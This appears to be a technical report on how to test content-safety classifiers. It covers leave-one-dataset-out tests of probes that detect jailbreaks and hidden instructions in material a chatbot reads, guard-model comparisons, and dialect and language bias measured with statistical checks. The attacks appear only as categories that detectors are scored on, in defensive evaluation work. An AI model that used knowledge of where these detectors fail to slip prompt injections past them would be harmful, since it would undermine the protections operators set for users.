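A test on messages from new people gives less information than the same number of independent messages would, because a classifier that misclassifies one of a person's messages will often misclassify others. If each person contributes m messages and the errors on two messages by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then n messages give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 50 people, 20 messages each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 messages are equivalent to about 208 independent ones. For the same number of labelled messages, an operator learns more by testing on a few messages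 from each of many people.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Authors in the same dataset still share a platform, a time period, a set of search keywords and a team of labellers. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the developer trains the classifier on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

In the workshop paper *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, applied this test to classifiers that separate malicious prompts from benign ones. He combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a chatbot's refusals) and instructions hidden in emails or other material that a chatbot reads. The benign ones include office emails and ordinary questions. The datasets differ in source and format as well as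 in who wrote them, so leaving one out only roughly approximates moving to new users.

Fomin gave each prompt to a language model, recorded the final-layer activations at the end of the user's message, and trained a linear probe on them. He scored the probe in two ways. For five-fold cross-validation, he split all the prompts at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. For the leave-one-dataset-out test, he merged two similar datasets and ran 17 rounds, each time training a new probe on all the datasets but one and testing it on the one left out. He then pooled the scores from all the rounds.

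With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. It scored a random malicious prompt lower than a random benign one about once in 250 pairs in cross-validation, and about once in 11 pairs on the unseen datasets. AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma 3 27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 for two smaller Qwen 3.5 models. All four cross-validation scores were nearly perfect, so they gave no sign that the Qwen probes would do much worse on new data.

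One likely reason for the gap is that 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by identifying the source. This can't be the only reason, because accuracy on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt was still 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset being tested was left out of training.

The size of the drop also varied a lot. Among the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy on one was 94.5% when the probe had trained on data from the same source and 69.1% when it hadn't, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The samples differed slightly between the two conditions. Results also depended on the language model. On a set of hidden instructions in the output of software tools, the Llama probe detected 98.9% and the smallest Qwen probe detected none. Fomin tried seven standard remedies,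 including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions in the activations that identify each dataset. The best raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points and the worst lowered it by 1.75.

Leaving out one dataset is an easy test if another closely resembles it. Two of Fomin's datasets contain direct harmful requests. Average accuracy on them was 71% when he left out one at a time, but 45% when he left out both. A developer should therefore group similar datasets and leave out the whole group, especially if the new users will send messages unlike anything in the collection.

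#### A linear probe against a larger network

Fomin also trained a two-layer network on the same Llama activations. The probe has 4,097 trained parameters and the network about two million, so comparing them helps show whether having fewer improves performance on new data. When tested on datasets left out of training, the probe had a pooled AUC of 0.912 and the network 0.841. At a threshold of 0.5, however, they were almost equally accurate, with the probe classifying 81.8% of the prompts correctly and the network 80.1%.

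Both results can hold because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, while AUC depends on how the scores rank. Suppose two classifiers are tested on five harmful and five harmless prompts, and each misses one harmful prompt and gets the rest right, so both are 90% accurate. The first gives its missed prompt a score of 0.45 and every harmless prompt a score below 0.4. All the harmful prompts still rank above all the harmless ones, so its AUC is 1. The second gives its missed prompt a score of 0.01, lower than every harmless prompt. Only 20 of the 25 pairings of a harmful prompt with a harmless one are then ranked correctly, so its AUC is 0.8.

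Many of the probe's misses seem to have come from a threshold set too high. When Fomin lowered it from 0.5 to 0.01, F1 over all the datasets rose from 0.79 to 0.85, so many of the malicious prompts the probe had missed must have scored above most benign ones. The larger network presumably gave more of its misses very low scores. Pooling could also have contributed, because each round trains a new classifier. If one round's scores are generally higher than another's, the pooled ranking gets worse even when the ranking within each dataset is good.

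The probe, the simpler classifier, was more accurate overall, but the network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets, the probe on four, and they tied on two. The probe's overall lead came largely from one dataset of nearly 10,000 malicious emails, where it caught 71% and the network 46%. Without that dataset, the network would lead by about 0.7 points. The confidence intervals for the two AUCs are only about ±0.002, but they account for the choice of prompts and not the choice of datasets, so testing on other datasets could easily change which classifier does better.

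Which method is more accurate can also depend on the language model. Fomin also fitted a weighted sum to a much longer list of features that a separate network extracts from the activations. It was less accurate than the probe on Llama, at 74.5%, but more accurate on Gemma, at 76.2% against the probe's 68.3%.

#### The probe against ready-made classifiers

Fomin then compared the Llama probe with three classifiers that he didn't train: Llama Guard 3, a small fine-tuned network called Prompt Guard 2, and Llama 3.1 8B itself, instructed to judge the prompt. For each comparison, he set the probe's threshold so that it flagged the same share of benign prompts as the other classifier. The probe's figures come from datasets left out of its training.

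| Classifier | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Hidden instructions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with an instruction | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

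Llama Guard did best on direct harmful requests, which its developers trained it to detect. The probe did better on hidden instructions than Llama Guard or the prompted model, but it did worse than Prompt Guard there when it was allowed to flag only 0.4% of benign prompts. These results are weak evidence about model size because the probe had trained on 16 related datasets from the same collection, while the others had only the training their developers gave them.

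The prompted model's performance also depended heavily on how its instruction was worded. Across four wordings, it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, and the wording that caught 93% also flagged 19% of benign prompts. If an operator tests only one wording, the results may reflect that wording more than the model.

### Sampling the new population at random

A random sample of the new users' messages is the most direct test, because it includes their actual mixture of topics, languages and harms. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled from all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, drawing 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and each of four mainly English-tweeting countries, 240,000 in all. Three annotators labelled each tweet under written guidelines, and the majority decided its label. Hateful tweets made up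 0.7% of the average sample.

The researchers then ran publicly available classifiers on these samples of random tweets, on existing academic datasets, and on HateCheck, a set of test cases written to probe known difficulties. Average precision was 87.2 out of 100 on HateCheck, 40 on the academic datasets and 9.4 on the random tweets. Scores also varied widely between languages.

Part of this gap arises only because hateful messages are rarer. The hypothetical classifier from the first section has a precision of 95% when 31% of messages are hateful, the share Tonneau and colleagues give as typical of English hate speech datasets. Its precision falls to 22% when 0.7% are hateful. A drop like this doesn't show that a classifier is worse at recognising hate in the new population.

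Recall when a fixed share of tweets is flagged is a better check on that, because it hardly depends on how rare hate is. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues found that the 1% of tweets with the highest scores included only 20% to 40% of all hateful tweets in most of the samples. The best available classifier for each language or country therefore missed most of the hateful tweets, even when it flagged more tweets than were hateful.

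The researchers found two plausible causes. First, ordinary insults and swearing made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample. Second, political hatred was common in most of the random samples but scarce in the academic datasets. Across the 12 samples, average precision was higher where the targets in existing datasets resembled the targets in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data in a language did not correlate significantly with performance. Twelve samples are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that developers should check what a dataset covers before considering its size.

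#### Three tests of the same classifiers in Nigeria

The earlier Nigerian study had a similar design but also trained its own classifiers, so it shows how scores for the same classifiers change with the test. Tonneau and colleagues scored each classifier on three sets:

- a held-out tenth of their training data, which they had collected with keywords and with a classifier's help;
- about 2,000 tweets to which ten different classifiers had given high scores;
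- the random sample of 30,000 tweets.

Average precision across the classifiers was 74 on the held-out data, 82 on the high-scoring tweets and 21 on the random sample. The best classifiers scored about 34 on the random sample. No threshold gave both precision and recall above 50%, even for a network further pretrained on 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets.

The classifiers ranked in much the same order on all three sets. An easy test can therefore be good enough for choosing a classifier but misleading about how well it will work. The ranking may not hold for classifiers trained on quite different data, though. XLM-T trained on American posts did as well on its own held-out data as any classifier trained on Nigerian tweets did on theirs, but it failed almost completely on the random sample. One reason was that it gave very high scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you", because one of the words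 is spelled like an antisemitic slur in American English.

Both studies describe Twitter during a particular period. An operator can copy their method for another service, but can't assume their error rates.

#### What it costs when harm is rare

The Nigerian random sample needed about 90,000 labels, three for each tweet, and produced 49 hateful tweets, which is more than 1,800 labels per hateful tweet. The annotators earned $12 an hour, so if each label took ten seconds, the sample cost about $3,000 in wages, or $61 per hateful tweet. Even with this many labels, the best average precision scores have a margin of error of more than four points.

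Finding k harmful messages by random sampling requires labeling about k/h messages, where h is the prevalence. An operator who wants 200 harmful messages at the Nigerian prevalence of 0.16% has to label about 125,000. In the HateDay samples, the number of hateful tweets out of 20,000 ranged from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India, though the paper also gives India's prevalence as 1.7%, which would be about 340. A miss rate measured on 31 tweets can be off by 15 percentage points or more.

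The false-positive rate is much easier to measure, since nearly every message in a random sample is harmless. With 5,000 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 2% has a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points. Precision also takes fairly little work to measure, because the operator only has to label messages that the classifier flagged.

Estimating how many harmful messages a classifier misses takes many labels because the misses are scattered among the messages with low scores. An operator can reduce the number of labels somewhat by sampling the high-scoring messages heavily and the rest lightly, then weighting each message by how many it represents. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million messages, and the operator labels 2,000 of the flagged messages and 10,000 of the unflagged ones. Each labeled message in the unflagged group represents 99. If the operator finds five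 harmful messages in that group, the estimate is 495 misses, with a standard error of about 220. The operator would know the classifier's precision to within about a percentage point, but would have only a rough estimate of the number of misses.

### The user at the tenth percentile

An average over a random sample can still hide people for whom the classifier fails. Suppose one classifier is 90% accurate for each of 100 users, and another is 98% accurate for 85 of them and 45% accurate for the other 15. Both average about 90%, but the second is wrong more than half the time for those 15 users. An average over messages can hide even more, because it gives the most weight to the people who post the most.

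Amazon-WILDS, a benchmark in which a model predicts star ratings from the text of product reviews, uses a measure that exposes this. Its test reviewers are absent from the training data. The evaluator calculates accuracy for each reviewer and reports the tenth-percentile accuracy, so about nine in ten reviewers get results at least that good. In the invented example, this figure is 90% for the uniform classifier and 45% for the uneven one. The evaluator doesn't need to know anyone's dialect, age or nationality, so the measure can reveal a problem in a group that nobody thought to check.

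A test on unseen users needs enough messages from each person. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% for everyone but the test has only ten messages per user, it will do badly on some users by chance, and the tenth-percentile accuracy will be about 80%. With 100 messages each, it will be about 86%. An operator can simulate this chance effect and check whether the measured gap between average and tenth-percentile accuracy is larger.

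A safety classifier's accuracy is even less useful for individual users than overall, because most users never send anything harmful. The operator can instead calculate each user's false-positive rate and report the ninetieth percentile, which the worst-affected tenth of users meet or exceed. Few users send enough harmful messages for the operator to calculate individual miss rates, so it has to measure misses across groups of users.

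## Measuring errors for each community of users

Wrongly flagging a harmless message usually hurts its author, while missing a harmful one usually hurts the people it targets. An operator who counts errors by community therefore has to group harmless messages by the community that wrote them and harmful messages by the community they attack. A classifier that rarely flags Igbo users' harmless posts could still miss most of the abuse aimed at those users.

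Measuring only one of the two error rates can make a useless classifier seem fair. A keyword list with no words from a language will flag neither harmless messages nor threats in that language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) points out that repairing one error can worsen the other. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of the harmless messages in a dialect and misses 15% of the harmful ones. Raising the threshold for that dialect might cut wrong flags to 5% but increase misses to 45%. Anyone who checked only the wrong flags would think the repair had worked.

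Calculating AUC within each community also helps. If a community's AUC is as high as elsewhere, the classifier ranks that community's messages well and the threshold is probably in the wrong place. If it is lower, moving the threshold mostly reduces one type of error by increasing the other, and the community needs a better classifier.

### African American English

African American English is a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people use. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied it in two widely used Twitter datasets. The first, from 2017, has about 25,000 tweets collected by searching for terms from a list of slurs and labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, from 2018, has about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words.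 They trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its errors on African American English with its errors on "white-aligned" English, the language typical of tweets from mostly white neighbourhoods.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 data: non-offensive tweets called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 data: offensive or hateful tweets passed | 1.1% | 7.9% |
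| 2017 data: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 2018 data: non-abusive tweets called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 data: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

(The first row is not quite a false-positive rate, because a hateful tweet that the network called merely offensive also counts as an error there.)

On the 2017 data, the network was more accurate on African American English than on white-aligned English, even though it wrongly labelled almost half of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive. This can happen because most of the dataset's tweets in African American English presumably carry the offensive label, so a network can achieve high accuracy on them by labelling nearly all of them offensive. An operator who compared only accuracy by dialect would conclude that the network favoured Black users.

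Some labels may wrongly mark harmless tweets as offensive, which would make the true rate of wrong flags even higher. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets, with and without information about dialect. Without it, workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. That fell to 33.1% when they knew the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the original labellers had no information about the speaker, and every error rate in the table depends on their labels.

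#### The same gap with a simpler classifier

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) used logistic regression on word counts instead of a neural network. They trained one classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They then collected 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly write in African American English and 14.5 million by people who mostly write in white-aligned English, and ran all five classifiers on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group.

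The classifier trained on the 2017 data labeled 17.3% of the tweets in African American English offensive and 6.5% of the others, a ratio of about 2.7. The one trained on the 2018 data labeled 17.8% and 8.0% abusive, a ratio of about 2.2. Sap and colleagues' neural networks, trained on the same two datasets and applied to a similar collection of tweets, gave ratios of 2.1 and 2.2. The comparison is rough because Sap and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities, whereas Davidson and colleagues counted flagged tweets. Still, the disparity was similar for a neural network and for a classifier with at most 10,000 word and phrase features, which suggests that it came from the training data.

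These are flag rates, and nobody had labelled which of the tweets were really abusive. The two groups might differ in how often they send abuse, or just in how often they use certain words. Davidson and colleagues tested the second possibility by comparing only tweets that contain the same word. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the 2018 data still classified 7.4% of those in African American English as hateful, against 2.7% of white-aligned tweets. Among tweets with a reclaimed form of the n-word, the classifier trained on the 2017 data classified 57.8% of those in African American English as hateful, against 64.5% of white-aligned tweets. Vocabulary therefore explains only part of the gap.

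#### Newer filters and other dialects

Classifiers tested since 2019 have shown the same problem. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) found bias against African American English in most of the scoring tools they tried, on tweets, YouTube comments and transcribed interviews. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a popular fine-tuned network, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15, respectively. He assumed that all the tweets were harmless, so his comparison has the same weakness as the 2019 flag rates.

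Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, avoided this weakness by testing the same content in different dialects. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts for image generators and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five kinds of English. A description of an unmade bed with an open laptop scored 0.07 in standard English on a filter called NSFW-T, and 0.69 in African American English. The filter is a small fine-tuned network with a threshold of 0.5. Over all the prompts, its results in three of the dialects were:

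| Dialect | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 28.4% | 78% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 11.9% | 78% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 23.9% | 66% |

On prompts in African American English, the filter flagged many more harmless prompts but also caught many more harmful ones, and its balanced accuracy stayed the same. The dialect seems to raise all the scores, and a different threshold could largely correct for that. On prompts in Chicano English, the false-positive rate rose by 28 percentage points while the false-negative rate fell by only 4.5, so the filter was worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Someone who looked only at the false-positive rates would see the same problem in both dialects.

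The direction of the error also depended on the filter. OpenAI's moderation service missed 70.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, 73.1% in African American English and 74.6% in Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues describe this as under-detection of dialect, but the extra misses are few compared with those in standard English. They also say that a third filter, LatentGuard, "over-flags" harmful prompts in African American English, because it caught 52% of them, compared with 37% in standard English. Most operators would want those extra detections, but the filter's false-positive rate also doubled to about 8%.

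To check whether the filters were reacting to any unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a separate language-and-image network. The typos did not produce the same errors. The study's main weakness is that its dialect prompts may not be realistic. Translating them back into standard English confirmed that they had kept their meaning, but not that real speakers would write an image prompt with "an'" and "da" in it. If the model exaggerated the dialects, real users would see smaller gaps.

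Current guard models and general language models also have trouble with words that a community has reclaimed. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave 300 posts containing one of three slurs to four moderation systems and four general models. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the eight reliably agreed with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. The moderation systems and the general models performed similarly. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Part of the disagreement may come from missing context, because the annotators were told to suppose that the post's author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task.

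### Eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston ran the most direct comparison of small and large classifiers across languages. One of them is chief executive of Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, another is its chief scientific officer and the third advises it. They argue that classifiers should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, which is one of the approaches Tuteliq develops. But they did not test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code and every classifier's output.

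The test cases come from HateCheck, an English test suite, and its multilingual successor, whose sentences native speakers wrote or checked. The harmless cases, about 900 per language, resemble hate speech on the surface. They include ordinary mentions of identity groups, replies that quote hate to oppose it, and swearing for emphasis. One example is "We fought hard for queer rights." The hateful cases, about 140 per language, contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. A classifier has to rank this implicit hate above the harmless cases.

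Sabadin and colleagues tested five classifiers:

- a keyword list covering more than fifty languages, built largely by translating an Italian original;
- a toxicity classifier fine-tuned from XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual network much smaller than the biggest guard models;
- Qwen3Guard in two sizes, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights;
- PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model with 7 billion weights.

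For comparison, they calculated the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases when the suites were built. Balanced accuracy equals AUC when the only scores are yes and no, so the two measures can appear in the same table. The first column averages over English, Mandarin, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German, Portuguese, French and Polish.

| AUC (balanced accuracy for the keyword list and the native speakers) | Nine languages, average | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
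|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The two Qwen3Guard models give the cleanest evidence about the effect of size because they belong to the same family. The larger one did far better in nine languages, slightly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi, so its average was higher but the gap between languages was wider. PolyGuard's training data included both Arabic and Hindi, but the model did no better in those languages than Qwen3Guard. The small toxicity classifier beat every guard model on romanised Hindi, perhaps because it had learned from more text of that kind. The keyword list, the only simple rule in the test, was no better than chance in any language.

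In 51 of the 55 pairings of a classifier with a language, the classifier did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had called 55% of the harmless cases hateful and so were easy to match. The standard was unusually high in English because the English test suite kept only cases on which most annotators had agreed.

The classifiers failed in different ways. Each cell gives two error rates, first the share of harmless cases flagged and then the share of implicit hate missed.

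| | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The keyword list never matched any of the Hindi test cases because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and the test cases are in Latin script, as much informal Hindi online is. Hindi speakers would look like the best-treated group for the keyword list and all three guard models if only wrong flags were counted, but all four systems missed more implicit hate in Hindi than in almost any other language. In Arabic, PolyGuard made both errors often, flagging 69% of the harmless cases and missing 16% of the hateful ones.

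The harmless cases are deliberately difficult, so these rates are much higher than an operator would see on ordinary messages. Sabadin and colleagues also used the guard models outside their intended purpose, giving them hate speech as if a user had typed it to a chatbot. The paper's wider claim, that a classifier which recognised behaviour would serve all languages more evenly, remains untested.

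### Ten African languages

Those eleven languages all have plenty of written text. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on ten languages that have much less, including Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Zulu. For the test, 155 African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts wrote questions meant to provoke bad answers from chatbots. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a short policy suited to the country, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it. Google Translate put the policies and conversations into the African languages. The 15 models then had to classify each conversation as following or breaking its policy.

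| F1 out of 100 | All in English | African conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3, general model (70B) | 99 | 88 | 77 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, general model (671B) | 98 | 83 | 81 |

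The first three models apply categories fixed by their developers, so their low English scores partly reflect a mismatch between those categories and the policy being tested. The other models apply the policy in the prompt. Even their scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because a program that calls every conversation a violation has an F1 of 67 if half the conversations break the policy.

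General models with billions of parameters did best, but size alone doesn't explain the ranking. When everything was in an African language, the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored far below the 20-billion one. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training made the larger model too narrow. That can't be the whole reason, because the larger ordinary gpt-oss model, without the extra safety training, also scored lower than the smaller one, 65 to 75.

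In the last condition, the models misclassified 24% of cases in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. Some of these errors may come from faulty translation. Native speakers checked only 20 translated pairs in each of four languages, and the other translations were filtered using an automatic quality score. *AfriGuard* also pairs prompts in ten African languages with English versions, so an operator can compare a classifier's errors on the same request in both languages.

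The Nyanja figure comes from only 39 test cases and the Luganda figure from 74. A rate measured on 39 cases has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, so nobody can tell which of the two languages the models handle worse.

### How large a gap to expect by chance

An operator who measures a classifier's error rate in ten communities will almost always find differences, even if the true rate is the same in all ten. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the operator tests 100 cases from each community. Each measured rate then has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such measurements are on average about 3.08 standard errors apart, so the expected gap between them is about 9.2 percentage points.

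In general, the expected gap is roughly d × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the common error rate, n is the number of cases per group, and d depends on the number of groups. It is about 1.13 for two groups, 2.33 for five, 3.08 for ten and 3.73 for twenty. Sabadin and colleagues' simulations, also with a true error rate of 10% everywhere, give these expected gaps in percentage points:

| Groups compared | 50 cases per group | 100 cases | 200 cases | 400 cases | 800 cases |
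|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Testing four times as many cases halves the gap between groups' error rates that chance produces. Adding groups widens that gap, so an operator who extends a test from five languages to twenty may report a larger gap even if the classifier hasn't changed.

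The bootstrap, a common way to put a margin of error on a statistic, redraws cases at random from the test data many times and recalculates the statistic each time. It works badly for the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, because chance already inflates the measured gap and redrawing the cases adds more noise. In simulations with ten groups, intervals that should have contained the true gap 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time when the true gap was 10 points. When the true gap was zero, they never contained it, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative.

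#### Shuffling the outcomes

A permutation test compares the measured gap in error rates between groups with the gap that would arise if group membership made no difference. The operator pools the outcomes, right or wrong, from all the groups, reassigns them at random while keeping each group's number of cases the same, and recalculates the gap. The operator repeats this several thousand times. The average of the shuffled gaps is the gap expected under equal treatment, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the measured one. The operator should keep cases from the same author or template together when shuffling, since their errors are correlated.

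Sabadin and colleagues applied this test to their own results:

| Classifier and error | Measured gap between best and worst language | Gap expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list, harmless cases flagged | 52.7 | 8.5 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless cases flagged | 11.2 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, implicit hate missed | 68.6 | 23.5 | below 0.001 |
| PolyGuard, harmless cases flagged | 12.3 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
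| PolyGuard, implicit hate missed | 39.3 | 12.7 | below 0.001 |

The larger guard models clearly protected some languages less than others, but the test found no sign that they flagged harmless cases unevenly. This undercuts part of Sabadin and colleagues' own claim that Arabic is the language PolyGuard "silences most and protects least". PolyGuard did protect Arabic least if Hindi is set aside, but the gap between Arabic and other languages in how often it flagged harmless cases was no wider than chance would produce. It flagged most of the harmless cases in every language, including Arabic.

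The expected gaps for missed hate are large because the suites contain only about 20 templates of implicit hate per language. Adding new templates would help much more than writing extra sentences from the same ones, which would add little.

#### How many cases each community needs

If the usual error rate is 10%, testing about 200 cases per group gives an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is 20%. Detecting a group whose rate is 15% takes about 800 cases per group. These numbers are roughly the same for 5, 10 or 20 groups, but false positives and false negatives each need a separate sample. Comparing ten communities therefore takes about 2,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful messages to detect a 10-point difference in either error rate.

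Harmless messages are easy to collect, but if harmful ones are as rare as hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, finding 200 of them in each of ten communities by random sampling would take about 1.25 million labels. Most operators will have to measure how often a classifier misses harmful messages using test cases written by members of each community, which only approximate real abuse.

Sabadin and colleagues also recommend reporting the error rate of the worst-served group with a Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% even when errors are rare. For a measured rate p from n cases, the 95% interval is

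(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

PolyGuard missed 15.9% of 145 hateful cases in Arabic, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.8% to 22.7%. Even if it had missed none, the interval would still extend to 2.6%.

### Young people and professionals

The dialect and language tests did not cover users' age or occupation. Both could matter a great deal, because teenagers and specialists use words that outsiders misread. If biologists send 1% of the harmless requests to a chatbot, and the classifier flags 30% of theirs and 0.2% of everyone else's, its overall false-positive rate is only about 0.5%.

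Complaints about Anthropic's biology classifiers showed that they wrongly flag some requests, but nobody can calculate an error rate from complaints without knowing how many harmless requests went through. To measure the rate, an operator could ask biologists and security staff for a few hundred requests from their ordinary work, have other specialists confirm that they are harmless, and count how many the classifier flags. The average error rate in the English part of UbuntuGuard was 5.7% for health and 6.5% for politics, but a rate for a whole subject doesn't show whether errors differ between groups such as nurses and worried parents, who may ask about the same drug in very different words.

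For young users, the operator should have teenagers help label the messages, since the Chinese participants in Li and colleagues' study called some messages harmful that adults had judged acceptable. Missed harms are harder to test for, because some of the worst harms to children involve no alarming words. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a stranger grooming a 13-year-old or from an older sister planning a surprise present. They know of no public dataset in any language that contains such pairs for grooming. A classifier that receives only the text must give both messages the same score, so a fair test has to include the sender's relationship to the child and the earlier conversation.

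## Finding out which cues the classifier relies on

An operator who knows that a classifier wrongly flags one community's messages still has to find out what in those messages triggers the flag. Often the trigger is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Testing on held-out data from the same source won't reveal a shortcut, because the cue works there too. The cue stops working when the classifier is used on messages from people who use the same words or sentence forms for other purposes.

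### How an identity term becomes evidence of abuse

Early toxicity classifiers at Jigsaw, a Google unit, gave the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" a high score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

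In Dixon and colleagues' test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, "gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, and about 58% of the comments containing it were toxic. A naive Bayes classifier would therefore multiply the odds that a comment was toxic by about 13 whenever the word appeared. Dixon and colleagues used neural networks, which can learn that context matters, but the data contained too few harmless uses of the word for them to learn this. On a forum where gay teenagers talk to each other, nearly every use would be harmless, and a classifier that relied on the word would flag many ordinary posts.

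*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists possible causes of such an imbalance: the mix of people on the platform, the labellers' prejudices, and how researchers choose which comments to label, which is the only one developers fully control.

To measure how much a classifier relied on identity terms, Dixon and colleagues put dozens of them into the same sentence templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. The false-positive rate varied widely between terms, whereas it would have been about the same for all of them if the classifier had not used the terms as a cue. The AUC over all the sentences was still 0.952, so someone who checked only that figure would not have noticed the problem.

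Calculating AUC separately for each term can hide the problem too. In an invented example from the same paper, a classifier has an AUC of 0.93 on comments about each of three groups: tall people, people of average height and short people. Its AUC on all the comments together is only 0.79, because it gives all comments about short people higher scores.

### Four tests for a shortcut

| Test | Result that points to a shortcut | What remains uncertain |
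|---|---|---|
| Train a text-only classifier on n-grams and give it the same test | It does nearly as well as the classifier under examination | Whether the two use the same cues |
| Replace the harmful content but keep the sentence form | The classifier still flags the harmless version | Whether it scores the harmful version higher |
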